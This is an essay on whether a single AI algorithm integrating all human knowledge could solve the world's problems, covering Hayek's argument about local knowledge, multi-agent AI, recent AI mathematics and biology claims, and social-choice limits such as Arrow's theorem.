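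Hayek's example is tin. If a mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price rises and manufacturers all over the world start to use less of it. Hardly any of them need to know why tin has become scarce.

A planner in 1945 had to wait for written reports. Today, phones report traffic jams within seconds, and a navigation app has more information about the roads than any driver. A model's own knowledge stops at the end of its training, but it can look up current information. AI agents working in shops, ports and farms could also report what they observe as it happens. This is a strong answer to the part of Hayek's argument about collecting facts.

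A single system is weaker where the knowledge doesn't exist until somebody has to choose. A navigation app can measure a delay, but not how much each driver would give up to avoid it. Drivers may not know either until they see the price of a toll road. A system could learn a lot by observing such choices, as online shops already do. But if it replaced the market and made the choices itself, it would no longer have people's choices to learn from.

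Some researchers would therefore accept Hayek's solution and use prices within AI systems, with software among the traders. Genewein and colleagues describe collectives of AI agents that use auctions and price signals to decide who does what, perhaps so well that no individual agent understands the overall result.

### Private, lost and contradictory claims

Other knowledge is easy to put into words, but people keep it to themselves or never record it. Companies hide their manufacturing methods, patients don't want strangers to read their medical records, and scientists often leave failed experiments unpublished. A model trained only on published successes will overestimate how often experiments succeed.

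Better recording could give a single system more to learn from. Automated laboratories could save every result, including failures, and agents could interview people whose experience nobody has written down. Developers can also train a model on hospital records that never leave the hospital. But a secret is often profitable only while others don't know it, so a better algorithm won't persuade its owners to share it. And nothing can recover what people knew if they died without leaving a trace of it.

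Contradictions would remain even if everyone shared everything. Lenat's Cyc project put conflicting statements into separate compartments. A more flexible method is to give each rival view a probability and adjust it as evidence arrives, as AIXI does.

Suppose a system gives an 80% probability to the view that a drug works and 20% to the view that it doesn't. A new trial then produces a result that is four times as likely if the drug doesn't work. Multiplying 20 by 4 gives 80, so the two views now have equal weight, at 50% each. The system doesn't have to choose between them, and it can recover if the first view turns out to be correct.

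The numbers are hard to choose. A thousand websites that copy one newspaper story provide only one piece of evidence, and a system that counts them separately will become far too confident. Disagreements about values are even harder to handle, since a trial can't settle what people ought to want.

Language models also have trouble reporting their own uncertainty. Their training text has no labels showing how certain each statement is, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that this is one cause of hallucinations, in which a model states something false as though it were true. They say the problem is smaller in newer models, but they don't know whether further improvements will remove it.

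### One mind or many

Hayek's market works even though nobody in it has all the relevant knowledge. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) takes a similar view of intelligence in general. It calls the idea of a single mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong".

Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of working together. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing and law let institutions outlive their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not know how they affected the wider economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents.

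Their evidence includes an experiment that two of them ran with others on reasoning models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. On difficult problems, these models often write something like a debate, in which different points of view question and correct each other. Strengthening this behavior made the models more accurate. Models rewarded only for correct answers also develop more of it.

These findings suggest that disagreement helps reasoning, but not that the disagreement has to be between separate minds, because the debate takes place inside one model. The history is open to a similar objection. People had to form groups because no brain can hold very much or copy its contents into another, and machines don't have these limits.

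Genewein and colleagues emphasise that copies of one AI system, unlike people, could store and exchange their experiences in full. The copies could even average the changes that each has made to its internal numbers while learning. If a thousand nurses each treat one patient with a rare illness, each learns from one case and perhaps tells a few colleagues. A thousand copies could each learn from all thousand cases. An AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers.

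But copies also share their blind spots, so a vote among a thousand copies of one model would remove random slips but keep any mistake that training had built in. Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human groups to parallel work and diversity, and say it is an open question how far nearly identical models can gain from diversity. Today's groups of agents often benefit from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation.

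A society of agents is one algorithm only in a weak sense. A computer can run a million programs by carrying out one step of each in turn, and the program that does this is a single algorithm. By that standard, all the software in the world could count as one algorithm, which makes the description useless.

A useful test of a single system is whether someone could ask it a question and get an answer that draws on everything its members know. Copies with a shared memory could pass, and Genewein and colleagues deliberately allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies. Agents that belong to rival companies would fail, because each company has reasons to keep some knowledge from the others. The mixed society that Evans and colleagues expect isn't an algorithm, since some of its members are people.

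Sharing knowledge conflicts with correcting errors, because members of a group who share everything become more alike, which makes their votes less useful for catching errors. Scientists manage this conflict by letting laboratories work separately and publish afterwards. A collective of AI systems could do the same, but someone would have to deliberately keep its members different.

### When everyone asks the same model

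People who all consult one model may also become more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, some writers received story ideas from a language model. Readers found their stories more creative and enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But these stories resembled each other more than those by writers who worked alone. Each writer had a reason to accept help that made the collection as a whole less varied.

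The loss of variety may depend on how developers train the model. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He asked people to write argumentative essays with and without a model's suggestions. Suggestions from a model tuned to follow instructions made the essays more similar to each other, but suggestions from an earlier model without this tuning did not.

Something similar may be happening in science. Qianyue Hao and colleagues, including James Evans, examined 41 million research papers in a 2026 study. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics in AI-assisted research was nearly 5% narrower. The study covers many kinds of AI over several decades, so chatbots can't be the main cause. One likely explanation is that AI draws researchers towards questions with plenty of existing data.

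Less variety among people would eventually affect the models too. If more internet text comes from a few models, or from people who follow their advice, later models will have fewer independent judgements to learn from. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that repeatedly training models on their own output, without careful selection, makes them stop improving or get worse. They also cite several methods that use such output successfully, so the decline isn't inevitable.

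Asking several models instead of one is sensible, but it helps less than one might expect because models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

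## Whether such an algorithm could solve the world's problems

Even a system that combined all human knowledge and avoided shared mistakes would solve only the problems that persist because knowledge is missing, and some problems persist for other reasons.

| What blocks a solution | Example | What more integrated knowledge could do |
|---|---|---|
| People know the facts but haven't connected them | A published proof that specialists had missed | Remove the block |
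| Nobody has made the necessary observations | What a newly found enzyme system does | Suggest better experiments, but not replace them |
| The answer takes too much computation | Choosing numbers from a long list so that they add up to a target | Sometimes remove the block with a better method |
| Carrying out the solution is slow or costly | Testing a vaccine | Shorten some of the work |
| People want different things | Which of three projects a town should pay for | Correct factual mistakes and suggest compromises |
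| People share a goal, but each gains by leaving the work to others | Cutting emissions | Make cooperation cheaper, or cheating easier to detect |

A large problem usually has several of these blocks. Ending malaria, for instance, needs better vaccines, people to hang bed nets in remote villages, and governments willing to pay for both.

### Connecting facts and finding new ones

In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that the language model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing research. The announcement was wrong, but the searches were useful because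 they found answers that even Bloom hadn't known about.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a more ambitious search. About 950 software agents running on Claude, the company's AI model, searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look, work that would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic calls the new system ART.

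Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The group hadn't published its findings, but it had used Anthropic's models for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had entered key results into the models in the process. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre raises the possibility that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on ART.

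The agents may have noticed in less than a day a pattern that most biologists had overlooked, as Anthropic says, or they may have owed their lead to unpublished work, as Mestre suspects. Outsiders can't easily tell which, partly because Anthropic didn't publish its exact prompts. Either way, at least one group already knew about the system, so the discovery is weaker evidence of new knowledge than the announcement suggested.

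Nobody yet knows what ART does. Anthropic's first experiments suggest that scientists might be able to program it, as they can CRISPR, but outside scientists hadn't reviewed the results when the company announced them. Human scientists ran all the experiments, and a system that had read every paper and every DNA database would still need someone to run them, because the answer isn't in any of those sources.

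### When the answer takes too much computation

Sometimes people have all the facts and still can't work out the answer. Suppose someone has a list of 100 numbers and wants to know whether any selection of them adds up to exactly a million. There are 2^100 possible selections, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

A better method, known since the 1970s, splits the list in half, works out the possible sums of each half, and looks for two that match. This takes roughly 2^50 steps, or 13 days at the same speed. The *OpenAI Math Collection*, a guide to mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, lists a new method that takes about 2^49 steps for a list of this length, or six and a half days. But with 200 numbers, the older method needs about 40 trillion years and the new one about 10 trillion. These figures leave out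 the details of each step, but they show that a clever idea can make a problem practical at one size while it remains hopeless at twice that size.

Searching for a proof is similar. As Klainerman explains, a program that goes through all possible proofs in a fixed formal system will eventually find a proof of a given statement if one exists, but this is usually far too slow. AI can make the search faster by suggesting promising steps and changing course when an attempt fails.

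The largest test of this so far came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The independent mathematicians who advised on the release did not endorse the results.

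A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The news site Retraction Watch, on a page headed *‘Give this paper a good review’*, reports that OpenAI revised 14 others. OpenAI said an internal audit discovered the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

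About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, worries most about the rest. He expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He says in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

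Even a Lean check can mislead, because the Lean code may not match the written proof. OpenAI published a Navier–Stokes proof in September along with a Lean version, and a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later showed that the two don't correspond. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

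*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. In another case, OSVerify found an error in a draft proof after twelve rounds of checks with leading AI models had found none. Both reports come from OSVerify's developers, but they suggest that several AI reviewers can miss the same mistake.

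Most of the known errors have been fixable, so the early checks support the view that better search removes real obstacles in mathematics. They also show that people now lack the time to check and understand the results. Li and colleagues draw the lesson for the intelligence explosion that the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of progress, because producing a possible result is different from validating it and using it.

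### Trials and the marginal returns to intelligence

In January 2020, the American company Moderna and US government scientists settled on the design of a COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Testing took most of the eleven months in between.

In the largest trial, about 30,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers waited to see who fell ill. By the final analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had caught the disease. A more intelligent designer could not have made the volunteers encounter the virus any sooner. A more effective vaccine can shorten a trial, though, because the difference between the groups becomes clear after fewer cases. If this one had prevented only a third of infections, the researchers would have needed many more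 cases to be sure it worked.

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much additional intelligence helps when other things stay fixed. Economists ask a similar question about labor when they study how much one more worker adds to a farm's output on the same amount of land. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

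He named five things that could limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He thought that intelligence would find ways around some of them over time, for example by designing experiments that need fewer steps. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, a large but limited speed-up of about ten times.

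Chan and colleagues accept that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. But they say that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. They add that these limits can slow good uses of AI more than bad ones. For example, a vaccine has to be manufactured, transported and given to people one by one, while a virus copies itself and spreads without help.

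Genewein and colleagues describe a race between AI's contribution to research and the growing effort that further progress requires. A small difference between the two rates has a large effect in the long run but is hard to measure at the start, so they expect forecasts to remain unreliable. Amodei was still optimistic in September 2026, when he told the UN Security Council that "profound progress" on ancient diseases could come soon. The ART enzymes he cited in the same speech show high returns to intelligence in searching a database, but not yet in curing people.

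### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Even a superintelligence would have limits. Genewein and colleagues list several, beginning with the laws of physics. A signal from London to Sydney, for example, takes at least 57 milliseconds because nothing travels faster than light. Physical work also takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter may be physically impossible to build.

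A superintelligence would also have to wait for events that it couldn't simulate accurately. If nobody can predict how a drug will affect people after ten years, someone has to take it for ten years. Nor could it observe everything precisely. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. (The real atmosphere is less generous, since errors at small scales grow faster.)

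Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, establishes further limits, as the list of numbers illustrated. Gödel's and Turing's results in logic establish others, and also prevent anyone from running a universal learner in full.

Genewein and colleagues warn that we can seldom tell from these limits whether a particular feat is possible, such as curing ageing, simulating a complete human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. The warning is fair because a limit can be real but very distant. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, so no law of physics stops a mammal from living much longer than people do, but that doesn't show that doctors could achieve the same in humans.

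Limits on computation often describe only the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard hard problem, yet in 2006 researchers found a tour of 85,900 stops and proved it was the shortest. Some limits are only conjectures. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which many computer scientists had assumed in order to show that certain problems must take a very long time to solve. If the disproof holds up, some of those problems may be easier than expected.

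### When people want different things

Better knowledge can end many political arguments. Two people who both want fewer road deaths may argue about a lower speed limit only because one of them thinks it won't work, and a reliable forecast would settle that. But if both accept that the limit would save ten lives a year and add two million hours to drivers' journeys, they can still disagree about whether it is worthwhile.

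The philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1740 that writers on morality often move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. A town with a complete list of consequences would still have to judge how to weigh lives against time before it could decide what to do. Moral realists can reply that there are facts about what people ought to do, and that a system containing all knowledge would contain these too. Most philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey (62%) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. But the system would need a way to discover moral facts, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. People who rejected its moral conclusions couldn't check them with an experiment.

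In 1973, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called many public problems "wicked", in contrast to "tame" ones such as a chess puzzle. Everyone can tell when a player has given checkmate, but with a wicked problem, people can't agree on what the problem is. How they describe it largely determines which solution they choose. If poverty is a lack of income, the government could send people money, but if poverty comes from a lack of skills, the government could build schools.

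Rittel and Webber added that planners of wicked problems never reach a clear end to their work and can't experiment freely. A city can't build ten motorways and keep the best one, for example. An AI system could help by simulating ten routes before construction starts, but it couldn't decide for the residents whether the problem is slow traffic or too many cars. Later critics, including the political scientists Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe, objected to drawing a sharp line between wicked and tame problems. They have a point, because most public problems contain parts that experts can solve once people agree on the aim.

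Suppose a town has defined its options clearly and can afford a hospital, a school or a road. Its three voters rank them as follows. The numbers in brackets, which matter only later, show how strongly each voter feels on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Hospital (10) | School (9) | Road (0) |
| Ben | School (10) | Road (2) | Hospital (0) |
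| Cara | Road (10) | Hospital (3) | School (0) |

Ann and Cara prefer the hospital to the school, Ann and Ben prefer the school to the road, and Ben and Cara prefer the road to the hospital. Whatever the town builds, two of its three voters would have preferred something else. If they vote between two options first and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so the person who sets the order can choose what the town builds.

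Other voting rules have problems of their own, as the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in a theorem he first published in 1950. He looked for a rule that could turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. It had to meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two options.
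- No single person's preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of them. More knowledge of the rankings wouldn't help, because his theorem already assumes the rule has everyone's complete and honest rankings.

Despite the theorem, a rule may work well for the rankings that people in a particular group actually have. For example, if the town were choosing how much to spend, and each voter preferred amounts closer to their own favourite, majority voting would consistently select the middle voter's favourite. But an all-knowing system can't rely on people's preferences fitting this pattern.

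### Bargains, strength of feeling and idealised wishes

Ann, Ben and Cara might do better to bargain than to vote. They could build a smaller school with a clinic inside it, and a system that knew a lot about buildings could find compromises they hadn't thought of. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains, compared with having no deal.

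For example, two countries have to divide 100 units of river water, and each unit is worth the same to both. If neither gets any water without a deal, the best split is 50 each, because 50 × 50 is larger than 60 × 40 or the product of any other split. If the upstream country can take 40 units without a deal and its neighbour still gets none, the product of their gains is largest when the upstream country gets 70, a gain of 30, and its neighbour gets the other 30. Bargaining settles the conflict, but it rewards the upstream country for its position on the river. It also leaves out anyone who isn't part of the negotiation, such as people who will need the water in a hundred years.

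Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to use more information than rankings contain. Adding up the numbers in the table gives the school 19 points, the hospital 13 and the road 12, so the school wins. The numbers also show that Ann would mind very little if she got her second choice, which her ranking didn't show. But adding them assumes that Ann's 10 means as much as Cara's 10. If Cara feels everything twice as strongly and her points count double, the road wins with 22. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless the measurements can be compared between people.

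A system might one day compare the strength of people's feelings by studying their brains. People would still have to decide whether stronger feelings should count for more, and some might exaggerate theirs for gain. As Hayek's argument about local knowledge suggests, some people also don't know how much they want something until they have to give up something else for it.

Yudkowsky suggested a more ambitious answer in 2004, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A superintelligent machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. Ann, for instance, might no longer want the hospital if she knew that the next town was about to build one. The machine would act where these wishes agreed, rather than on people's present wishes, and it would need more agreement to do something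 than to refrain.

Many critics doubt that the wishes would agree. Philosophers have argued about ethics for centuries without converging, though people do change their minds when they are better informed. The answer might also depend on how the machine extrapolated, because the same person could reach different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order, and nobody has said which order is right. The philosopher Adrià Moret objected in 2023 that it would be wrong to consult only humans and leave out animals that can suffer.

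Even if the method worked, people might reasonably reject it. Someone who wants to keep their religion may not care that a wiser version of themselves would have given it up. Requiring the machine to hold back where people's wishes differ answers part of this criticism, but the more they differ, the fewer of the world's problems the machine would be allowed to fix. Yudkowsky soon considered the essay out of date.

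### Agreeing on a goal and still missing it

People can want the same thing and still fail to get it. Suppose ten countries are deciding whether to cut emissions. Each cut gives all ten countries a benefit of 1 unit, but the country that makes it loses 3. If all ten cut, each gains 10 and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. A country that doesn't cut while the other nine do gains 9, and a country that cuts alone has a net loss of 2. Each country therefore does better by not cutting, whatever the others do, even though all ten would be better off if everyone cut than if no one did.

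The ten governments probably know this already, so an algorithm could help more by changing their incentives than by explaining the problem. If it found a technology that cut the cost from 3 to 0.8, each country would gain by acting alone, and the problem would disappear. If it made cheating easier to detect, a treaty could punish it, and in this example a penalty of more than 2 would be enough to deter it.

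Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, chemical companies developed substitutes for the gases that damaged it, and countries that joined the treaty restricted trade with those that didn't. In the 2010s, scientists noticed from air measurements that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell within a few years. Knowledge was essential, but it worked because governments had already agreed to a treaty and were willing to enforce it.

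### Whether the goal makes sense

A goal can fail to make sense because it contradicts itself, because nobody can say what would count as achieving it, or because people couldn't agree to want it. Each of these is true, to some extent, of the goal of solving the world's problems.

Solving the world's problems is a contradictory goal if it means giving everyone what they want. When two states each want sole control of the same city, satisfying one creates a problem for the other. A weaker goal, such as solving only the problems everyone wants solved, is not contradictory. Holding all human knowledge in one system is not contradictory either, because the system can record that people disagree without treating both sides as true.

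Some of the world's problems have a clear definition of success. The campaign against smallpox succeeded when nobody caught the disease any more. Ending poverty is less definite, because people first have to decide how much is enough. Specifications can go wrong even in mathematics, and a computer can confirm every step of a proof without checking that the statement is the one people meant. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a manuscript in OpenAI's collection whose result concerns only two-dimensional shapes of a certain type. The Lean version leaves this condition out, as OpenAI acknowledges in its notes.

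A dispute in physics is a larger example. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. It also described related material as a completion of the Standard Model, physicists' current theory of particles. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post by a critic, objects that this material has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model. If the critic is right, the proof could be correct and still not answer the question physicists care about.

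Mathematicians share more aims than most people do and have unusually exact standards of success, yet they disagreed about whether they wanted what OpenAI had released. Infobae reports that Michael Douglas of Harvard welcomed the release as the start of a new era. The Association for Human Mathematics called it a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company.

Klainerman explains part of the resistance. He thinks it is a mistake to see proving theorems as the main purpose of mathematics. In the nineteenth century, Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then showed why, through the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and his ideas changed algebra. Mathematicians who mainly want that sort of understanding won't be satisfied with a machine that produces correct but opaque proofs.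 Many people would still accept an opaque proof, or a cure that no doctor understood, rather than have none.

A more modest goal is a system that answers any question people ask it. The person asking chooses the aim and can judge each answer separately, so people don't have to describe a world without problems or agree that they want one. Taken literally, even this goal is impossible, because Turing proved that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop. A system that may say only yes or no also can't correctly answer "Will you answer no to this question?" These cases matter little in practice, though, and a system that could answer most clearly stated questions would still be extremely useful.

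Its success would also depend heavily on the people who used it. Genewein and colleagues note that people would still have to use a superintelligence to produce things they find worthwhile. Someone would have to choose the questions and take in the answers. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the 40-page list of summaries of OpenAI's manuscripts overwhelming. Users may also have conflicting goals. An upstream country could ask how to keep more of a river's water, while its downstream neighbour asked how to take it back. Even if the system answered both questions well, the countries might be no closer to sharing the water.
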